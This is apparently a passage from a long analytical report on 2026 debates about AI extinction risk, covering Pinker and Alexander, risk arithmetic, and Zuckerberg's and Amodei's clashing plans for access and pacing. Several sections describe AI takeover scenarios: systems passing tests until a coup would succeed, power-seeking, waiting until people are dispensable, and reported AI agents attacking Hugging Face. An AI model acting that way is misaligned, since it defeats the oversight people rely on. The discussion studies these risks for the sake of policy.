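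Mowshowitz found this claim so modest as to be obvious, but its modesty makes it easier to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that nearly every way of training a superintelligence ends in disaster, whereas Amodei only has to show that some ways do and that nobody can yet reliably tell which. The 2026 tests support Amodei's claim quite well but don't come close to supporting the book's title.

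### Whether there would be a second try

Optimists can reply that before companies build a superintelligence, they will have built many slightly weaker systems and fixed a great many faults in them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that success with systems too weak to take over doesn't show what a system strong enough to take over will do. Similarly, a dictator's bodyguards may pass a loyalty test every day for ten years because a coup would have failed each time, so the dictator learns very little about what they will do on the first day a coup would succeed. Amodei shares part of this worry. He notes that models behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem could arise in training and never appear in a test.

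Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI industry leaders contradict themselves by predicting superhuman minds within a few years while assuming there will be time to align them by trial and error. He has a point, at least about the leaders with the shortest timelines.

Another hope is that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as rival countries do. Amodei doubts this because companies use similar training methods, which may fail in the same way. If ten AI systems each had an independent 10% chance of turning against people, the chance that all ten would do so is one in ten billion. If they shared a single flaw, that chance could be as high as 10%. Mowshowitz adds that people are a poor model for how AI systems would check one another, since each person can be in only one place and eventually dies, while an AI can run as many copies as its hardware allows.

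A superhuman AI might also be cautious itself. Another LessWrong commenter on Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* argued that an AI somewhat smarter than people would face its own alignment problem, because a still smarter AI might not share its goals. It might therefore put off full self-improvement until it knew how to do it safely. But the commenter expected such an AI to take over anyway, and thought a takeover was more likely to end in extinction if the AI was less than superintelligent, because it couldn't be as careful as it might want to be. Someone else replied that companies would have trained the AI to do research above all, so it would probably carry on with the research.

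The premise that there will be a single decisive attempt depends heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a month, hardly anyone will learn from the failures in between. Over twenty years, there would be many serious but not fatal failures, and people would have time to respond. This dependence on speed makes the premise the least certain of the four, and the one that measurements of AI research can most help us assess.

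### Whether anyone can build it

Newport doesn't think the question will arise. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic are "not able to create superintelligent AI", that nobody knows whether such machines are possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He thinks the companies avoid the problem by claiming that their models will solve it, an idea he traces to the 1960s.

Pinker is right that nobody has a blueprint, but nobody had one for a machine that could solve the Navier–Stokes problem either. Companies built that machine by training larger models for longer on harder problems, and they still can't explain in detail how it works. The lack of a design is a good reason to doubt that someone will build a fusion power station next year, because a power station needs one, but it is a weaker reason to doubt what a trained system will do.

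Newport could still be right that several breakthroughs are missing, but he doesn't say which ones, so it is hard to tell whether the companies are getting closer to them. His practical advice is still sound even if he is wrong about this. He thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way, and he wants AI companies to make useful products and follow ordinary safety rules instead of racing.

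The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) has a similar view in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He was answering Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought some of what he said was true. But he argued that constant talk of extinction had made AI's real harms worse, and he told viewers not to worry about extinction by 2030, which leaves open whether to worry about it in later decades.

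### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Steven Pinker has been sceptical of doom scenarios since his 2018 book "Enlightenment Now". On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, angry at some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) refused because he considers such debates a spectator sport that rewards "zingers and gotchas". He praised Alexander's integrity but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser. Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November.

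Pinker and Alexander agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in which the novelist awards points to each man, Robbins (2026) notes that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree about what kind of thing an AI is.

Pinker thinks the doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others.

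Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point a model will surpass people. He said he needed nothing more philosophical than that. He also pointed out that Pinker has written well about the general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Alexander sees one in AI too, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each.

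AI models' skills do tend to improve together, but this is easier to explain than the similar pattern in people. Companies train each new model with more computing power and on more data of every kind, so we should expect its skills to rise together. The average also hides large gaps between skills. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at monitoring a training run than at writing the code that serves its models to users, and the models that excel at mathematics have failed to design a single useful test for METR.

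Pinker is therefore right that intelligence is uneven, but the safety researchers' argument doesn't depend on its being even. People have power over bats even though bats navigate much better in the dark. An AI that was far better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning would be dangerous even if it was bad at writing poetry. Alexander has the stronger argument on this point.

Alexander is also right about the predictions. In 2022 he and Pinker discussed models that couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to answer correctly and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

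Those predictions were badly wrong, which suggests that Pinker's idea of intelligence led him to expect too little. His other arguments are unaffected, because someone can be wrong about how capable AI will become and right about what it will do with its abilities. Alexander concludes more broadly that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to level off at any particular point, such as just below human ability. That is fair, but by the same reasoning nobody knows that it will level off far above human ability.

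A related argument is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* describes an email discussion with Pinker that began with an article Hanania wrote on the subject. If each extra bit of intelligence brings less power than the last, a machine twice as clever as the cleverest person might not have much of an advantage. But the same argument might have led chimpanzees to underestimate the power humans would gain over them by being more intelligent.

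### Experiments, motives and power stations

Pinker's point about knowledge is better. He argues that any intelligent system's knowledge is limited by what it can observe and test, so thinking alone would not make it omniscient. Amodei accepts this limit, which also slows the search for a cancer cure. It makes the fastest scenarios much less plausible, such as an AI inventing a new kind of weapon and using it the same day.

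The argument that an AI would need years of experiments to work out how to defeat humanity gives much less reason to dismiss a slower loss of control. An AI that writes software can test it in seconds, and millions of copies can talk to millions of people and learn what persuades them. An AI can also learn from the many experiments people have already published. Anyone who relies on this argument against doom should also apply it to the optimists' claims, because an AI would then need years of experiments to work out how to cure ageing too.

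Pinker's best-known argument is about AI's motives. In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, he mocked the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Evolution gave some animals that drive because it helped them have offspring, but AI systems are not bred to compete for mates.

Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, including some who love Pinker's books, were dismayed that Pinker seemed not to know about instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky thinks an AI would seek control because it would help the AI achieve its goals, not because the AI would enjoy being in charge.

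Pinker has therefore answered an argument his opponents don't make, but his basic point still has some merit. Most people would find more money useful for nearly everything they want, yet most never rob a bank, partly because they would get caught and partly because they think it is wrong. An AI likewise has a reason to seek power, because power is useful, but other things it has learned may outweigh that reason.

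The evolutionary argument also has a flaw. AI systems didn't evolve, but they learn from the writing of people who did, and that writing is full of ambition and revenge. Amodei thinks a model could pick up a power-seeking personality without calculating what power is good for. If he is right, an AI could learn an alpha-male lust for domination from us without having evolved one.

According to Robbins, Pinker is also reassured that AI depends on people to make its chips and generate its electricity. Alexander expects people to hand those over. Pinker's reassurance is sound for now, because an AI that wiped out humanity this week would soon have nobody to repair its power stations, and a sensible one would know that. But this protection lasts only as long as AI needs people, and companies are spending enormous sums on robots and automated factories so that they will need fewer of them. In "AI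 2027", the AI waits until it can manage without us.

### What a 10% risk would change

Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins reports that Pinker calls figures like these "moods with decimal points".

Pinker has reason to complain, because nobody has calculated these numbers from data and there is no record of past extinctions by AI to check them against. In remarks quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he had already said that people who fear AI build a long chain of reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

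A conclusion becomes less likely with each uncertain premise it depends on, as the optimists' own argument showed. Someone who gives each of the three disputed premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 51% chance, far below the certainty that "everyone dies" implies. But the two sides don't need the same amount of confidence. Someone who gives each premise only a 46% chance still gets about a 10% chance of catastrophe. To get below 1%, they would have to give each premise about a 21% chance or less.

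Plenty of experts give figures in this range. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no ties to a company. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. The survey shows that the worry isn't confined to people who sell AI or make a living from warning about it. It doesn't show that 10% is correct, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world.

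Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). He judged the risk from current models to be low.

Suppose the true chance that AI kills everyone is 10%. Optimists are then right to say that it probably won't, and Amodei can call the odds good. But it doesn't follow that we should build AI as fast as we can.

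Andreessen's reason for hurrying was that delay costs lives. A year's delay costs at most the 62 million people who die in a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. It therefore saves more of the people now alive than it costs if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. How hard that is depends on how much risk there is to remove:

| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk that a year's delay has to remove |
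|---|---|
| 33% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 7.6% |
| 2% | 38% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 0.5% | More than all of it |

If the chance of doom is 10%, a year of extra safety work needs to remove only about a thirteenth of the danger to be worth the delay. If the chance is 0.5%, a year's delay can't be worthwhile on these terms, and Andreessen's impatience makes sense. So the optimists' argument works only if doom is very unlikely or safety work is nearly useless.

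The table favors them, because it ignores future generations and assumes that AI would stop all deaths immediately. If AI saved only a tenth of those lives in its first year, every figure in the right-hand column would be a tenth as large. But the table also assumes that a delay can't make things worse, as it might if a less careful company built the AI first.

If the choice is between using AI now and never using it, then by Charles Jones's figures (with γ at 2), a 10% risk is too high to accept for wealth alone but acceptable for lives twice as long.

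Someone who shares Pinker's low opinion of such estimates can discount them. A person who sees a one in five chance that Hubinger's 10% is about right, and otherwise no risk, should put the risk at 2%. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to remove more than a third of the danger, which is a lot to expect from one year's research. That is a respectable reason to oppose a delay, but it depends on how much safety researchers can achieve in a year, which is a different question from whether the paperclip maximiser is preposterous.

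## Zuckerberg and Amodei in 2026 on who should control AI and how fast it should advance

If a small risk of catastrophe justifies caution, somebody has to decide how fast AI advances and who gets to use it. In 2026, the heads of two AI companies gave nearly opposite answers. On 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg proposed in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that companies give superintelligence to everybody, and he warned against delaying American releases by even a month. On 12 September, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

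### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. He doesn't understand why anyone who thinks AI will eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He worries most that a single company, government or AI could have superintelligence to itself. He doesn't think a benevolent superintelligence would solve this, because people want conflicting things and any single system would have to favour some people over others.

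Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are now, when the richer side can often afford better representation. He thinks the same is true of business and computer security, and concludes that the safest course is to spread superintelligence widely and let people check one another.

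Zuckerberg also argues that AI will matter more for invention than for automation. In his view, a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but there is no limit to the useful things a superintelligence could invent for them. Since computing power is finite, he expects people to use it for valuable inventions rather than to replace workers, and he predicts that employment will grow over time.

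This argument about jobs has the same weakness as Andreessen's appeal to comparative advantage. Suppose inventors bid up the price of computing until a year of AI accounting costs $500,000, while a human accountant costs $80,000. The accountant's job is safe this year. But if the cost of the AI's work falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for a fixed level of ability, it will be about $38,000 next year. To keep protecting the accountant, demand for inventions would have to grow about as fast as AI gets cheaper.

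### When equal access protects people

The lawyer example works because a trial is a contest between two sides, with a judge. Even in a trial, giving both sides access to AI wouldn't make them equally powerful. Zuckerberg wants to offer free versions and sell extra computing power through an auction, so a rich litigant could still buy much more computing time for an AI lawyer.

Computer security is a harder case, because an attacker needs only one flaw. An AI might find 95 of the 100 flaws in a program. If the owner and the attacker use the same AI and it misses the same five each time, the owner can fix everything the attacker would find. But if they miss different flaws, the attacker will almost certainly find at least one of the five that remain. So wide access can help defenders, as Zuckerberg expects, but they have to use the AI before attackers do and install the repairs.

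Zuckerberg seems to accept this. He wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that officials can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished models. He also writes that those who keep bad actors in check must always have more power and resources. This policy is sensible, but it would give some people better AI than others.

Equal access to AI helps least against biological weapons. If three billion people had an AI that could design a dangerous virus and one in a million wanted to use it for that, there would be 3,000 potential attackers. Everyone else's AI might design a vaccine within a day, but factories would still need time to make it. Zuckerberg would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and he wants regulators to approve treatments faster. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds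 for decades but have rarely done so. He would change the strategy if cases of harm began to emerge.

But a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said it was making the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, public and would soon do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. If such a model turned out to help people make weapons, Meta could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working.

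### Keeping control of the AI itself

Platformer wrote that the most worrying part of Zuckerberg's essay was his attempt to turn AI safety into a question of who has power, when researchers still don't know how to control the systems themselves. Zuckerberg does discuss losing control of AI, but his answer is again a balance of power, this time between people and AI.

He worries that a self-improving AI could learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers. But he also thinks any laboratory that refuses to let its AI improve itself will fall behind. He proposes that laboratories give self-improvement enough computing power to stay competitive and devote a large majority of it to people's own goals.

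On his own figures, a majority isn't enough. If a self-improving AI has a share *f* of all computing power and becomes *e* times as efficient as the rest, it matches everyone else combined when:

f × e = 1 − f

An AI with 20% of the computing power needs only a fourfold advantage to match the other 80%, and one with a hundredfold advantage needs only about 1% of the computing power to match the rest. The balance would last only if people's own agents received each improvement almost as soon as the AI found it, which depends on the AI, or the company that owns it, agreeing to share.

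Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced technology, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and steer companies towards tools that people can control.

### Power through one platform

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* supports Zuckerberg's aim but objects that "access is not power". Someone who relies on a Meta agent for their finances, health and career can use a superintelligence, but Meta can change it, charge more for it or close their account. If three billion people depended on the same company, its owner would have more power than any newspaper owner ever had.

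Zuckerberg offers some protection against this. He promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people tell their agents, and he has given Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and check that each release meets them. He says it wouldn't be in anyone's interests for him to decide alone. But he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and a board can't restrain a founder for long if he can replace its members.

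Open weights are a better protection, because people can run the model on their own computers, outside Meta's control. But that also makes a dangerous model hard to withdraw. Zuckerberg can't fully protect people from both Meta's control and dangerous models, and he doesn't say how dangerous a model would have to be before Meta kept its weights private.

He also claims that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, companies will have solved alignment, because people won't adopt agents they don't trust. Social media feeds are a good reason to doubt this, because billions of people use Meta's, and Altman gives such feeds as his example of misaligned AI. A popular product gives people something they want, but it may not serve their goals, let alone keep obeying them if it became powerful enough to refuse.

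### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) kept his old hopes for medicine. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. But he now thought companies had to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thought that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He gave no calculation for this, but said that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

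He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

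Amodei calls this pacing and distinguishes it from halting development. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked for mandatory testing and thought more aggressive regulation might be needed later. Three months later, he also asked for a slower pace.

He also said he hadn't supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more useful to study, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

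He is probably right about alignment research, but an earlier pause could have given governments more time to train inspectors, write laws and negotiate with China. That work takes years, and they could have started it without advanced models to study.

### The industry's answer

Altman and Musk replied the same day. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (both quoted in Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also agreed by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

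Some of their employees had asked for something similar in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people who work at leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory warned that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

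Agreeing with a principle is easy, and none of the short public replies committed a company to a date or a number. Amodei gave some numbers on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

There he set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous model, even one that a company used only internally. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and hold back more capable models until safety and security had improved enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and didn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

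The speed limit is the most original of these ideas. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait is meant to keep them away from recursive self-improvement that no person directs or understands. At the other extreme, AI already writes code for filtering data, which nobody finds alarming.

Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait, as an experiment. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

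### How much time this buys

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of these measures with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Share of a year |
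|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Under 1% |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 8% |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | 10% |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | 35% |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 29–42% |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it, and they can use what they have learned when training begins in January. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly more than two or three days, but it would have to be a hundred times larger to give Amodei most of the year he wants.

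The waiting periods do better because they apply to every major new model. Even so, a 60-day wait for each model gains only 126 days in total, about as much as a full stop lasting two of those waits, because companies continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At that rate, each wait would have to last nearly six months to gain a year. Amodei wants regulators to be able to lengthen the wait substantially, so the law could eventually gain a year, though not under its opening terms.

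These figures are uncertain, and the two analyses aren't independent because they use the same group's model. Both analyses also assume that companies will stick to the wait throughout the period of fastest progress, when they would be most tempted to abandon it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he thinks the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he had thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 km/h, but that the actual offer was closer to 85.

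That is a fair judgment of how much time the measures gain, but Amodei said the purpose of the six-week delay was better security. If Anthropic uses those weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, the delay could matter much more than three days of progress. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to check this by comparing the company's security in January with its security in November. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

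Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it while the rest of the world would gain two or three days. That poor trade-off is the best argument for applying the same rules to every company.

### China and the company in front

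Zuckerberg objects to delay mainly because foreign laboratories could overtake American ones. He thinks even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is usually no more than 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, the United States couldn't be sure of staying ahead if it slowed down alone for two years.

Lifland draws a different conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which requires a deal with China. He would pause American AI research now to show that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would restart research and go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

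Pacing American AI development would also slow China somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is awkward for Zuckerberg, who wants export controls to slow foreign laboratories but also wants American companies to release open models, which those laboratories could download. He also defends training one model on another's answers.

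Another worry is that pacing would protect whichever company is already ahead. A complete freeze would, because nobody could catch up. But a waiting period mostly holds back the leader, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, which the leading company will usually have. Its rivals can meanwhile keep copying what it has already released. Audits and evaluators cost money, but they are a minor expense for companies that spend billions on a model.

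Pacing could help all the leading companies at once. Each has to spend enormous sums on its next model because the others do. If they all waited, each could sell its current model for longer. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making agreements like that, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. It matters who writes the rules, because a legislature could require the same delay in public and change it later, whereas the companies could use a private agreement to protect their profits while claiming it was for safety.

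### What a motive can show

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that every proposal in Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any that get in its way. Émile Torres (2026) complains in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent. James O'Sullivan makes a similar case in "The Politics of Superintelligence", published in the magazine Noema. These critics think people who gain from a story about the future shouldn't decide what to do about it.

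Testimony is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to give it. Suppose an AI executive would call AI the most important technology in history 95% of the time if that were true, and 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing the executive say it then has a Bayes factor of about 1.06, which would raise a 50% belief to about 51%. The statement is almost no evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it either, because an executive who would say it either way will sometimes be right.

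A motive also doesn't affect evidence that other people can check. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct even though OpenAI profits from it. The motive matters much more when a company asks for trust, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Hopeful and fearful essays can both serve their writers' interests. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes Zuckerberg's future as mainly good for Meta. That is a reason to look hardest at the claims Meta needs most, such as the claim that popular agents must be aligned. Amodei's warnings may advertise how powerful Claude is, and the rules he proposes might suit his company. But a critic could attribute a call for speed to greed and a call for caution to protecting a lead, so these motives don't show which advice is good. Critics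 have interests too, since attacking unpopular billionaires wins readers, but that doesn't make Karpf wrong.

Shares in Anthropic rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh. Investors don't seem to have seen it as much of a sacrifice, though one morning's price can move for many reasons. The company's behaviour is better evidence than its motives, and the more serious question is whether it keeps its promises when they become expensive.

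On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which is what Karpf's theory would predict. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) listed Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. Pinker considers most doom scenarios preposterous and Tegmark has campaigned for years against the risk of extinction, so people who disagree about the danger can evidently still distrust a company's promises.

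Amodei believes a careful leader can pull its rivals towards better practices, so what the statement alleges isn't quite a contradiction. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz answers that this strategy also makes everyone race faster, and is a bad trade-off if the best practices are still far from good enough.

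Karpf, Torres and O'Sullivan are most convincing on who should decide how fast AI advances. A judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside from its case even if she would rule fairly. Similarly, Amodei could be completely honest and right about the danger and still be the wrong person to set the pace.

Karpf applies this to the embedded evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator earning $80,000 would soon apply for one. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He argues that bank inspectors can do their work because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Part 2 partly meets this objection, since Amodei now wants a law that requires evaluators at every leading company. METR has also shown some independence by publicly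 disagreeing with Anthropic's risk report. But until such a law passes, Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave.

### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November the argument moved from which people should control AI to whether people should stay in control at all. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, people would die if humans refused to let it decide. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once the cars are safer than human drivers.

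Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases," though he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

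Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Musk, by contrast, repeated his view that people will become like pet Labradors, though he has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting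 on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei's reply (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, 2026).

The distinction is sound, and most of the remarks Mills quotes fall on the permitted side. The exception is the one about an economy in which AI distributes resources, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

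Wang's position is no more consistent. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg, his chief executive, had written that letting an AI direct its own goals is "not inherently harmful by itself", provided the balance of power favours people. That goes further than anything Mills quotes from Amodei. Zuckerberg also wants billions of people to rely on agents that manage their health, careers and money. Although each person would hand over only their own decisions, together they would give agents control over a large part of how society runs.

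It may help to ask whether people could reverse a decision. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can go back to its previous timers if it dislikes the result. A country that lets AI diagnose every illness and stops training doctors for twenty years would have nobody left to take over, even if its parliament had freely voted for every step.
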